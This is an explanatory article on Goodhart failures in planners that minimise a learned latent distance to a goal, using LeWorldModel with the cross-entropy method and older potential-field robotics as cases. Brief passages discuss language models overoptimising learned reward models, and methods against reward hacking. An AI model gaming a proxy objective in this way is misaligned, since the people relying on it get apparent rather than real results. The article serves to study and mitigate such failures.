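# Goodhart failures when planners minimise a learned distance to the goal

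## What does a planner do when it minimises a learned distance to a goal?

A world model is a neural network, or a pair of them, that predicts the results of an agent's actions. Given the current camera image and a possible action, it outputs a description of the next moment. It can then take that description and another action to predict the moment after. An agent can plan by running many action sequences through the model, comparing the predictions and carrying out the sequence with the best one. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) dates the use of predictive models for control to the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers mostly wrote the equations themselves. Neural networks now learn the model from recorded data, often directly from video.

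The planner needs a number to rank its forecasts. In much current work, that number is a distance. The user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, and the planner looks for the actions whose forecast comes closest to it. Sometimes the planner shrinks this distance while the agent ends up further from the goal.

That system is LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues presented in *LeWorldModel* in March 2026. It is small, with about 15 million parameters, and trains on a single graphics card in a few hours. It has become a standard test case. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen recent papers that try to improve planning with LeWM or similar models.

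### What LeWM learns

LeWM has an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns a camera frame of 224 by 224 pixels into a latent, a list of 192 numbers. The predictor estimates the next latent from recent latents and actions. One predictor step covers five actions in the simulator.

The training data are recorded episodes of images and actions. They contain no rewards, no task descriptions and no record of how far any frame is from a goal. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

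loss = ‖predicted next latent − actual next latent‖² + λ · SIGReg(latents)

The first term penalises prediction error. With this term alone, the encoder could reduce the error to zero by mapping every image to the same vector. This failure, called collapse, would also make the distance to every goal zero, so the planner could not tell which plans end closer to the goal. The second term, SIGReg, prevents collapse by pushing the distribution of latents towards a normal distribution that is equally wide in all directions. It projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection departs from a normal distribution. The weight λ is 0.1 by default.

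The first term in the loss compares a prediction, one predictor step ahead, with the latent it was meant to match. The second shapes the overall distribution of latents. Neither involves distance to a goal. The loss never compares two states fifty steps apart, so it doesn't require the distance between two latents to grow with the number of steps between their states, and any such growth is a by-product.

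### One planning cycle

LeWM plans with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, called candidates. It keeps the candidates whose predicted outcomes have the smallest learned distance to the goal, then samples new ones around them and repeats.

1. The encoder turns the present image and the goal image into latents.
2. The planner draws 300 candidates at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each candidate holds 25 actions, so where an action is a pair of numbers, a candidate is a list of 50.
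3. The predictor runs each candidate forward for five steps, using its own output as the next input, and arrives at a final predicted latent. Those five steps are the horizon, and they cover 25 steps in the simulator.
4. The planner scores each candidate by the squared Euclidean distance between its final predicted latent and the goal latent: C = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖². Later work often calls this the L2 cost.
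5. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest candidates, the elites, and resets the mean and variance of its sampling distribution to theirs. Then it draws 300 new candidates and scores those.
6. After 30 rounds the agent carries out the mean of the last distribution, all 25 actions of it. The camera takes a new image and the cycle starts again.

Engineers call this pattern of planning, acting and replanning model predictive control. Replanning limits the damage from forecasting errors, since each cycle starts from a real image. Many controllers replan after one or a few actions, but LeWM by default carries out the whole plan before replanning.

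Maes and colleagues give 30 rounds for one of their tasks and 10 for the others, but You and colleagues report that the released evaluation code runs 30 on all of them. At 30 rounds, one cycle scores 9,000 candidates and takes 45,000 predictor steps. Each frame is a single short vector, so this still takes only about one second, according to the project page for *LeWorldModel*.

Step 5 uses the cost only to rank candidates, so squaring or doubling the distance leaves the 30 elites the same. The quality of a cost for CEM therefore depends on whether it ranks the right candidates first. Planners that follow the slope of the cost, as gradient descent does, also depend on its exact shape. CEM is not guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan when the cost has several local minima. It also returns the mean, a sequence that it may never have scored.

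LeWM uses a terminal cost, which depends only on the last predicted latent. Other planners use a running cost, summed over all the predicted steps. One example is PLDM, which Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*.

### Why use a learned distance at all?

The textbook alternative is a reward, a signal that someone has to supply to score each state for the task. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, had a robot practise on hundreds of objects without supervision, and they point out that a true reward signal is typically unavailable in such settings. A goal image is much easier to provide, and it also makes the model reusable. Sobal and colleagues flipped the sign of the planning objective to turn an agent that reaches a given state into one that avoids it, with no retraining.

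Ebert and colleagues describe a severe problem with measuring the distance to a goal image pixel by pixel. The robot's arm and its shadows take up a large part of the image, so they dominate the total difference. As a result, the planner often matches the arm to its position in the goal image and disregards the smaller objects it was supposed to move.

For example, suppose the arm covers 400 pixels and a cube covers 20, and each mismatched pixel adds 1 to the cost. A plan that parks the arm correctly but leaves the cube in the wrong place has a cost of 40, from the 20 pixels the cube wrongly covers and the 20 it should cover. A plan that delivers the cube but leaves the arm elsewhere has a cost of 800, so the planner chooses the first plan. The cube's share of the cost also stays at 40 whether the cube is just beside its target or across the table, so moving it closer does not lower the cost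 until it overlaps the target.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, plotted the pixel cost along a workable trajectory for a manipulation task and found that it did not fall as the robot made progress. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) reports a further problem with tasks that have stages. When a robot must carry an object from A to B, minimising pixel distance usually sends it straight to B without the object.

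When a planner measures distance between latents instead of images, the number of pixels an object covers no longer fixes its share of the distance. The encoder has to keep whatever helps the predictor, and there is some evidence that LeWM's latents contain the right facts. On a simple navigation task, Maes and colleagues could read the agent's position off the latent with a linear formula, at a correlation of 0.996 with the truth. But being able to extract the position from the latent's 192 numbers does not guarantee that a plain distance over all 192 reflects it.

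### The test tasks

Most of the recent experiments use the same few simulated tasks. The success tests below for TwoRoom, Reacher, Cube and PushT come from You and colleagues.

| Task | What the agent does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | A dot moves around a floor plan of two rooms. One door in the dividing wall connects them, and the goal is in the other room. | The dot comes within 16 pixels of the goal position. |
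| Wall | The same kind of problem in another implementation: a dot passes through a door to reach the far room. | The dot comes close to the goal position. |
| Reacher | A flat arm with two joints moves into the pose in the goal image. | The joint error falls below 0.05 radians. |
| Cube | A robot arm picks up a cube and puts it at a target place. | The cube's centre is within 4 cm of the target. |
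| PushT | A pusher, which cannot grip, shoves a T-shaped block into a target pose. | Pusher and block are within 20 pixels of the goal pose, and the block's angle is within 20 degrees. |
| Metaworld | A robot arm does one of a set of tabletop jobs, such as reaching for a point or opening a drawer. | Each job has its own test, usually a distance to a target. |

The usual score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent passes the test before it runs out of steps. LeWM's standard protocol takes a random frame from a recorded episode as the start and the frame 25 steps later as the goal, a gap called the goal offset. The goal is known to be reachable because the recorded episode went from one frame to the other. The agent gets 50 steps, in which LeWM's default planner makes two plans.

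You and colleagues also test offsets of 50, 75 and 100, with a budget of twice the offset. A plan covers 25 steps, so when the goal is distant, most or all of the candidates stop well short of it. The planner must then pick the one that gets furthest towards the goal out of thousands, so in these longer tests the learned distance has to measure progress over a long stretch.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for tasks with the same name. In Sobal and colleagues' TwoRoom, the dot must come within 1.4 pixels of the goal in an image 64 pixels wide, about 2% of the width, whereas a threshold of 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide is about 7%. *Wall* is the version of the two-room environment from DINO-WM, a world model that plans in the features of a ready-made vision network, and *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) reports 185 edits between it and PLDM's version. The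 choice of start and goal also matters. Under LeWM's original protocol, 38% of sampled Cube pairs pass the success test before the agent moves, according to You and colleagues, who cite Sun, Zhao and Zhang (2026) for the figure. In their own protocol, You and colleagues discard such pairs. The planner varies too. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes and colleagues count at least five recent papers that each use their own implementation of CEM.

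### True cost, proxy cost and the assumption between them

The *true cost* of a state is the number of steps or the path length still needed to reach the goal. In TwoRoom, it is the length of the shortest path through the door. For tasks with objects, researchers have to approximate it. On Cube, for example, You et al. use the distance from gripper to cube plus the distance from cube to target, which ignores the difficulty of grasping.

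The *proxy cost* is the quantity that the planner minimises in place of the true cost. For LeWM, it is the squared latent distance. The planner has no access to the true cost, so it cannot detect when the two diverge.

An *order reversal* is a pair of states, or of plans, that the proxy cost ranks one way and the true cost the other. For example, one dot on the TwoRoom floor plan could be against the wall, with the goal 20 pixels away on the other side and the door 70 pixels along the wall, while a second dot is in the doorway. The first dot is 20 pixels from the goal in a straight line but about 140 on foot, and the second is about 70 pixels away by either measure. A planner that minimises straight-line distance prefers the first dot, even though moving there from the doorway would lengthen the agent's walk to the goal. LeWM measures distance in a 192-dimensional space rather than on a floor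 plan, but it can produce the same kind of reversal.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. A planner optimises the learned distance hard. It may score 9,000 candidates in a cycle, and it keeps those with the lowest distance regardless of why it is low.

*Rank correlation* summarises how well two orderings agree. The usual version, Spearman's, ranks the same states by each cost and compares the ranks. With n states, no ties, and d for the difference between a state's two ranks, it is

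ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is +1 when two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Suppose a proxy ranks five states by distance to the goal but swaps the two furthest. Then Σd², the sum of the squared rank differences, is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Swapping the two nearest instead also gives 0.9. If a planner can reach all five states and picks the one with the lowest proxy distance, the first mistake is harmless, but the second makes it pick the wrong state. A high rank correlation therefore shows that the proxy orders states well overall, but not whether its errors affect the states the planner will pick.

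Planning by latent distance assumes, as You and colleagues state, that a latent closer to the goal latent corresponds to a state closer to the goal in the environment. In the terms above, the proxy cost and the true cost must rank states in the same order, at least among the states the planner has to choose between. This is a reasonable first guess because neighbouring states tend to look alike and respond alike to the same action, so a model trained to predict should give them similar latents. But that argument applies only to neighbours, so it gives no reason to expect the right order between two states that are both far from the goal. You and colleagues find that in LeWM the order holds only close to the goal.

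## When does lowering a proxy cost raise the true one?

Since CEM uses a cost only to rank candidates, a proxy cost can have completely wrong values and still be safe to minimise. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, call a latent space aligned with a planner's decisions if, for any two candidates i and j,

proxy cost of i < proxy cost of j if and only if real cost of i < real cost of j

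A planner needs the proxy cost to rank correctly only the states that one plan can reach. If the state with the lowest proxy cost is farther from the goal than another reachable state, the agent makes less progress than it could. If it is farther away than where the agent started, lowering the proxy cost takes the agent away from the goal.

Optimising a proxy can give a poor true score even when the two scores are highly correlated on average. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) simulate a recommender that adjusts its suggestions to a user's replies, with a single setting for how strongly it adjusts. They compute the true and measured scores from the same formula for the user's satisfaction, except that the measured score underestimates how far past suggestions shift the user's tastes. Over 100,000 random settings, the correlation between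 the two scores was 0.8, but the setting with the best measured score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting by the true score.

### A goal at the end of an arc

Lowering the proxy cost can raise the true cost even without randomness or prediction error. Consider a road that runs three quarters of the way round a circular lake of radius 1, from the goal at angle 0 to the other end at 4.71 radians. The agent can only move along the road, so the true cost of a state is the distance left to travel, which on a circle of radius 1 equals the state's angle θ. The proxy cost is the straight-line distance to the goal across the lake, 2 sin(θ/2).

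| Angle (true cost) | 0 | 0.7 | 1.57 | 2.8 | 3.14 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chord (proxy cost) | 0 | 0.686 | 1.414 | 1.971 | 2.000 | 1.968 | 1.726 | 1.414 |

The chord grows with the angle up to 3.14, directly across the lake from the goal, and then shrinks. Suppose the agent is at 3.5, where the chord is 1.968, and each plan can move it by up to 0.7 in either direction. Moving towards the goal, to 2.8, raises the chord slightly to 1.971, while moving away, to 4.2, lowers it to 1.726, so the planner moves the agent to 4.2. On the next cycle the agent moves to the end of the road, where it stays. By then the proxy cost has dropped by 28% and the true cost has risen by 35%.

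Longer steps do not help at first. If a plan can cover a distance r in either direction, the difference between the two options is

chord(θ − r) − chord(θ + r) = −4 cos(θ/2) sin(r/2)

Beyond 3.14 the cosine is negative, so the expression is positive and the step towards the goal has the higher proxy cost, whatever the value of r. This changes only when the road ends. The shortest chord on the far side is 1.414, at the very end, and states on the near side have shorter chords only at angles below about 1.57. The planner therefore makes the right choice only when it can reach one of those states. From 3.5, it would need plans that cover more than 1.93. Retreating to the far end makes the mistake harder to undo, because the planner would then need plans that cover more than 3.14.

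This proxy doesn't help an agent at 3.5, because it puts every state the agent can reach beyond 3.14 in the wrong order. This is true even though the proxy is zero only at the goal, so its global minimum is in the right place, and it orders all states up to 3.14 perfectly. Over evenly spaced states on the whole road, its rank correlation with the true cost is 0.70.

Sampling more candidates makes the planner more likely to retreat. A planner that happened to draw only the end points 2.8 and 3.3 would correctly pick 2.8, because the chord at 3.3 is longer, at 1.994. A planner that draws 300 end points will almost certainly find one near 4.2. The far end of the road is a spurious basin, a region far from the goal where the proxy cost is lower than in its surroundings.

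The arc is an idealisation, but it would produce the pattern that You and colleagues found, in which LeWM's distances order states correctly only near the goal.

### Random errors and the optimiser's curse

Imperfect predictions cause a different kind of error. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the score a planner gives a candidate into a real-outcome cost and a prediction error. The real-outcome cost is the same learned distance, applied to the image the agent would actually reach. Suppose the errors are independent of one another and of the real outcomes, and Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

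Take the extreme case in which all N candidates are equally good. Their scores then differ only by their errors, and the planner picks the candidate whose error flatters it most. To see how large that error will be, write X for the largest of N such errors. For any positive λ,

exp(λ E[X]) ≤ E[exp(λX)] ≤ N exp(λ²s²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The second holds because X is one of the N errors, so exp(λX) cannot exceed the sum of exp(λ × error) over all N, and each term in that sum has the expected value exp(λ²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[X] ≤ (log N)/λ + λs²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log N)/s, where

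E[X] ≤ s √(2 log N)

A Gaussian is symmetric, so the same bound applies to the most negative error, the one that matters when the planner minimises. On average, the chosen plan looks better than it is by at most 3.4s when N is 300, the number of candidates in one of LeWM's rounds, and by at most 4.3s when N is 9,000, the number in a full planning cycle. The exact averages are somewhat lower, about 2.9s and 3.8s, and the bound becomes tight only as N grows very large. Decision theorists call this overestimate the *optimiser's curse*.

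When all candidates are equally good, the curse makes the planner underestimate the cost of its choice but doesn't worsen the outcome, since any other choice would have turned out the same. When the candidates differ, Jia and colleagues prove that the real cost of the chosen one exceeds the lowest available by at most 2s√(2 log N) on average. If the real costs are also Gaussian, with a spread twice that of the errors, then 80% of a candidate's apparent advantage is real. Under these conditions, searching harder still improves the real outcome on average, with diminishing returns, whereas on the arc it makes the outcome worse.

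If the model overestimates the cost of every candidate by the same amount, their order doesn't change, so s should count only the part of the prediction error that varies between candidates. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues scored stretches of recorded demonstrations and found that about half of the squared error was common to all the stretches for a given task.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that CEM does not satisfy the assumptions behind these bounds. The proofs require candidates that do not depend on the model's errors, but CEM draws each new round around the candidates it has just scored as low in cost, including those whose costs it has underestimated. The model's errors also tend to grow as actions depart from its training data. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the bounds as predictions to test. On Metaworld, with the DINO-WM model, they compared predicted and real costs for plans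 that had undergone different degrees of selection. The median real cost was 0.58 below the predicted one for a known solution, which no search had selected, and 0.14 below for the stretch with the lowest predicted cost among 100 demonstration stretches. For the candidate with the lowest predicted cost in CEM's final round, it was 0.29 above. This change is in the direction the curse predicts, but CEM's candidates also lie further from the training data, so selection may not be the only cause.

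### When a few errors are enormous

Gaussian errors are rarely much larger than their standard deviation. Under heavy-tailed distributions, very large values are still rare but far more common than under a Gaussian. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write a measure M as the sum of the true goal G and a discrepancy ξ. They show that heavy tails make a large difference to what happens to G when someone keeps only the options with the highest M. (A planner minimises a cost, so its case is the same with the signs flipped.) In all but one of their results, ξ is independent of G.

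If the true goal G and the discrepancy ξ are both Gaussian, the correlation between the proxy M and G among the top options shrinks towards zero as selection becomes stricter. This is called a weak Goodhart effect. It sets in extremely slowly when the discrepancy is small. If the spread of ξ is a tenth that of G, the correlation becomes negligible only when the selector keeps roughly one option in 5 × 10²¹. The expected value of G keeps rising even as the correlation shrinks.

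Now suppose that G lies between 0 and 1, while ξ follows a power law, so the chance of a value near x is proportional to x^−β. Selecting for a higher M raises G at first but lowers it past some point. M and G then become negatively correlated among the top options, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong Goodhart effect. This happens because a power-law error that is at least x exceeds x by x/(β − 2) on average, so the expected excess grows with x. An option with a low G needs a larger error to reach the top group, so when it does, it overshoots the threshold by more on average. The highest values of M therefore tend to belong to options with a low G.

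If the selection becomes stricter still, the expected value of G falls back to that of a random choice, because the error then makes up nearly all of M and carries no information about G. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a similar result for reward models trained on human feedback, where optimising a heavy-tailed proxy can end up no better than not optimising at all.

The outcome depends on whether G or the discrepancy has the heavier tail. If G also follows a power law and its tail is heavier, the correlation among the top options tends to 1 and selection works very well. The danger arises when the discrepancy has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for this case, which is that with an overall correlation ρ, keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That threshold is about 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. CEM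 keeps 10% of its candidates in a single round, which would call for a correlation of about 0.995, and it repeats the selection up to 30 times. The rule assumes an independent, heavy-tailed discrepancy, so it does not show that CEM fails at lower correlations. It does show that a correlation of 0.9 provides little reassurance when nobody has examined the tail.

Selection can make the final expected outcome worse than a random choice only if the error depends on the goal. Independent errors, however heavy their tail, can at most cancel the whole benefit of selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors. The expected value of G then falls without limit as selection continues, even though the errors average zero at every level of G.

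On the arc, too, the error depends on the true cost. The chord understates the remaining distance by 0.04 at an angle of 1, by 1.5 at 3.5 and by 3.3 at the far end, so the understatement is largest for the states farthest from the goal. These errors are bounded and have no heavy tail, so a proxy can mislead a planner even without heavy-tailed errors.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, G and ξ are jointly Gaussian and G has the larger variance. Selection then keeps raising G whatever the correlation between G and ξ, even as M becomes uninformative among the top options. They call this a benign Goodhart effect. The variance condition guarantees that M and G are positively correlated before selection. On the part of the arc beyond 3.14, however, the chord and the angle are negatively correlated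 from the start.

In the second case, G follows an exponential distribution and ξ a power law, with large errors more likely when G is small. Selection drives the expected value of G to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, the fall is *faster* when the errors have a lighter tail. So once errors depend on the goal, the weight of their tail is no longer a reliable guide to how dangerous they are. (Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word "strong" for cases like this one, where the goal falls to its minimum. By their definition, a return to the level of random choice is only weak.)

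### How large a gap keeps the order safe?

Wang and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask when latent distance is certain to rank two plans correctly. They make two assumptions about all the candidates the planner considers:

- The predictor's final latent is never further than ε from the latent of the state the plan actually reaches.
- The encoder stretches and shrinks distances only within limits. If two states are a distance d apart, their latents are at least μd and at most Ld apart, for fixed positive numbers μ and L.

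Let plan i have a lower real cost than plan j. Its latent cost is then at most L × (real cost of i) + ε, and the latent cost of j is at least μ × (real cost of j) − ε. The order is therefore certain to survive if

μ × (real cost of j) > L × (real cost of i) + 2ε

For example, let μ = 1, L = 1.5 and ε = 0.1. A plan with a real cost of 1 is guaranteed to rank ahead of any plan whose real cost exceeds 1.7. It may also be ranked correctly against plans with real costs between 1 and 1.7, but this isn't guaranteed. If a search has narrowed its candidates to real costs between 1 and 1.2, no pair of them is guaranteed to be ranked correctly.

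In practice, CEM narrows its candidates as it searches. On PushT, Wang and colleagues found that the rank correlation between LeWM's latent cost and the real cost fell from 0.403 among random candidates to 0.227 halfway through the search and 0.036 among the final elites. The latent cost therefore hardly helps to choose among the elites. They may still be good plans, since any correlation shrinks when the things compared are nearly alike. In a separate check of 100 combinations of start and goal, the rank correlation was generally higher when a larger share of pairs had a large enough gap relative to the scatter in the costs. The correlation between that share and the rank correlation was 0.895.

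The real cost in this theorem is a norm, a generalised straight-line distance, of the difference between two simulator states. On PushT, it uses seven coordinates, including the pusher's velocity. It does not count steps or path length, so the guarantee does not cover the arc.

Suppose first that a state on the arc is a position in the plane and the encoder copies it. Then μ and L are both 1, ε is 0, and the latent distance ranks every pair of states correctly by straight-line distance. The arc breaks the premise that the real cost is a norm of the difference between states, because distance along the arc is not such a norm.

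If we instead treat the angle as the state, the true cost is a norm and both assumptions hold, but the encoder distorts distances heavily. L is 1 and μ is only 0.30, because the encoder turns a path of length 4.71 into a chord of length 1.41. With these values, the condition guarantees that a state has a lower proxy cost than the far end only if its angle is below 1.41, which is a little stricter than the exact threshold of 1.57. The condition therefore guarantees nothing about the state at 2.8.

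Walls have the same effect as curves. In the TwoRoom example, the dot was 20 pixels from the goal in a straight line but 140 pixels away by walking, so even a latent that recorded its position perfectly would have a μ of at most 1/7 for walking distance. Moving the door further away would lower that bound further. Being able to find the dot's position from the latent, or to predict it accurately, does not raise μ.

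### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart failures into four kinds, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain at more length. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also gives compact definitions. Applied to planning, they look like this:

| Kind | What goes wrong | A case in planning |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal by some noise, and selecting on the proxy also selects for lucky noise. | The optimiser's curse |
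| Extremal | The proxy and the goal are related differently at the extremes. | Actions far from the training data, where prediction errors grow |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together in the data, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. | A robot arm that matches its position in the goal image and leaves the cube behind |
| Adversarial | Another agent manipulates the proxy. | None in the single-agent tasks |

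Demski and Garrabrant's example of causal Goodhart failure is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. The robot arm is a close parallel. In a successful recording, the arm and the cube both end up where the goal image shows them, so the arm's position is good evidence of the cube's. It is no longer good evidence when a planner moves the arm without the cube to lower the pixel distance.

The arc fits the extremal kind best, since the chord grows with the angle near the goal but shrinks as the angle grows far away. The fit is imperfect because, in Demski and Garrabrant's account, strong optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the proxy works, whereas an agent at 3.5 starts outside that range. They also suggest that as optimisation gets stronger, the four kinds tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. On the arc, comparing two candidates is enough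 to produce a reversal, so even a light search can cause one.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that any sufficiently rich search space contains some elements that implement adversarial strategies, but a sequence of 25 pushes is probably too simple to implement one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models trained against a learned reward, also set adversarial Goodhart aside, on the grounds that its models were not capable enough.

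The remedies also differ. For regressional failures, one can replace each raw score with a Bayesian estimate, which pulls noisy scores towards typical values. This removes the predictable disappointment, but it changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others or the noise has a structure that can be used in the estimate. Shrinking all scores by the same proportion keeps them in the same order.

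Demski and Garrabrant discuss *quantilisation* as a response to extremal failures. The agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f of a trusted distribution of actions, such as past demonstrations, instead of taking the single best action. If the proxy overrates actions by c on average over the trusted distribution, it overrates the selected ones by at most c/f on average. With f = 0.1, the average error can grow at most tenfold. Someone still has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate c. On the arc, an agent at 3.5 that picked at random from the tenth of its moves with the lowest proxy cost would still retreat, though slightly less far.

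### The geometry of overoptimisation

The work so far scores each option as a single item. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied agents that collect a reward at every step, and gave a geometric reason why the true reward often rises at first and then falls. They used the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, and its current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

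Each policy has an *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of each entry times the reward for that action in that state. If we treat the occupancy measure as a point and the reward as a direction, the total reward measures how far the point lies in that direction. The points that policies can achieve form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces, and its corners are policies that involve no randomness.

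Optimising a proxy reward means moving a point through this shape in the direction of the proxy. While the point is in the interior and the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the point hits a face, it has to slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. For example, if the proxy points north and the true reward north-east, a point moving north might hit a face and slide along it in a direction 60 degrees west of north. Each unit of movement then raises the proxy by cos 60° = 0.5 but lowers the true reward by about 0.26, since cos 105° ≈ −0.26.

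Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens by generating random rewards in small environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and mixing pairs of rewards to get proxies at various angles from the true one. The true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure includes drops of any size and depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so we can't infer much from it about how often a learned distance would fail.

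The same picture leads to a stopping rule. Suppose that the designer does not know the true reward but is confident that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. If the current direction of movement is at an angle φ to the proxy, every possible true reward still rises as long as φ + θ stays below 90 degrees. The gain in proxy reward per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, so the optimiser should stop as soon as

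(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector)

where the length counts only the directions in which occupancy can change. With θ at 30 degrees, that means stopping when the proxy improves at less than half its maximum rate. In the example with the wall, θ is 45 degrees and the threshold is 0.71, so the rule stops the optimiser at the wall, before the true reward falls.

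In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but by stopping early the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The protection also fails if the true angle is larger than θ.

The rule would be hard to apply to a planner on the arc. Beyond 3.14 radians, the direction that lowers the chord is opposite to the direction of the goal, so the angle between them is never below 90 degrees. There are no diminishing returns to signal the problem either, because the chord falls faster as the planner moves away from the goal, from 0.18 per unit of distance at 3.5 radians to 0.71 near the far end.

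Short sight causes the failure on the arc, whereas Karwowski and colleagues found that short-sighted agents suffered less from Goodhart's law. If the agent at 3.5 moves 0.7 per step and adds up the chords of all future steps, giving each step γ times the weight of the one before, then walking to the goal gives a lower total than settling at the far end when γ is above about 0.54. Below that, the longer chords early on, as the agent passes the point opposite the goal, outweigh the shorter ones later.

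Later work has tried to avoid relying on a single stopping point. Karwowski and colleagues had already described a policy that maximises the worst-case reward over all true rewards within the angle θ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a related approach for rewards correlated with the proxy. Its algorithm trains a classifier to estimate how the policy's occupancy differs from a reference, computes the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation, improves the policy against that reward and repeats. A more common safeguard is to penalise the policy for straying from a trusted one, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that this penalty has an inherent weakness when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, even when the penalty is applied to the occupancy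 measure.

All these methods need some outside knowledge of how far the proxy can be wrong. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that for general-purpose AI, nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, because the gap between the proxy and what the developer wants can't be described mathematically. This is a serious objection to early stopping in general, but it has less force for planners in simulation, where researchers can run each candidate, measure its true cost and see where the proxy stops ranking candidates correctly.

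## Where had planning and control met this before?

Engineers ran into order reversals decades before anyone learned a distance from video. They wrote their distances by hand and usually applied them to the exact state of a robot or puzzle, so most of the older cases show what a wrong order does when there is no prediction error.

### Attraction and repulsion

In *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, Khatib (1986) wanted robot arms to avoid obstacles, even moving ones, while the arms worked. High-level path planning ran several orders of magnitude slower than a robot can respond, so he used a field of forces instead. The goal attracts the robot, every obstacle repels it, and the robot follows the sum of the forces. His controller for the PUMA 560, an industrial arm, ran 225 times a second.

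The forces are the downhill slopes of a potential, which acts as the proxy cost:

U = ½ k d² + ½ η (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)²

Here d is the distance to the goal, ρ is the distance to the nearest obstacle surface, and k and η set the strengths of the two forces. The repulsive term applies only where ρ is below a limit ρ₀, and it grows without bound as the robot nears the surface.

A straight wall is enough to create a false minimum. Put the goal at the origin and a thin wall along the line x = 1, reaching 3 units to either side of the middle. The robot starts at x = 3, directly across the wall from the goal, and k, η and ρ₀ are all 1. As the robot approaches, the goal pulls it forward with a force of x, and the wall pushes it back with a force of (1/ρ − 1)/ρ², where ρ = x − 1. The two forces cancel when ρ is about 0.62, so the robot stops at x = 1.62. If it drifts sideways, the wall still pushes it straight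 back, while the goal pulls it towards the middle. The potential at this point is 1.5. Any route round the wall crosses the line x = 1 at least 3 units from the middle, where the attractive term alone is at least 5, so a robot that only moves downhill never reaches the goal.

Without the repulsive term, the robot would still get stuck, this time against the wall. The shape of the obstacle does matter. A round pillar pushes the robot away from the pillar's centre, so a robot slightly to one side is pushed further to that side. At the balance point, this push is always stronger than the goal's pull back to the middle, so the robot slides around the pillar.

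Khatib acknowledged that in a cluttered environment local minima can stop the robot short of its goal. He thought local procedures could free it, but that the method would still be limited on complex tasks because it uses only local information about the surroundings. He proposed combining the method with a slower high-level planner that supplies intermediate goals. In the wall example, one intermediate goal just beyond the end of the wall would be enough.

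### Potentials without false minima

Rimon and Koditschek looked for a potential that has no such traps. Their solution, which they set out in full in *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992), is the navigation function. *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (2026), a recent application, gives its two defining properties:

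- Its only minimum is at the goal, and every other point where the slope vanishes is a saddle, from which some direction leads down.
- It has the same value, its maximum, on every wall and obstacle surface.

For a round room with round obstacles, one formula that satisfies both is

φ = d² / (d^(2κ) + β)^(1/κ)

where d is again the distance to the goal. β is a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the outer wall. It is positive in free space and zero on every surface. At the goal φ is therefore 0, and on any surface it is exactly 1. As Rimon and Koditschek showed in *Exact Robot Navigation using Cost Functions*, a large enough value of the single parameter κ removes all local minima among round obstacles. Raising κ moves the remaining balance points towards the obstacles' surfaces, and behind a round obstacle they are saddles, as with the pillar.

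The saddles cannot be eliminated. If every starting point led smoothly downhill to the goal, the flow would shrink the whole free space to a single point. That is impossible in a room with a pillar, because a loop around the pillar cannot contract to a point without crossing it. LaValle's planning textbook makes the general argument in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*. The saddles do little harm in practice. According to Filippidis and Kyriakopoulos, the starting points that lead to a saddle form a set of measure zero, so a robot placed at random has zero probability of starting at such a point.

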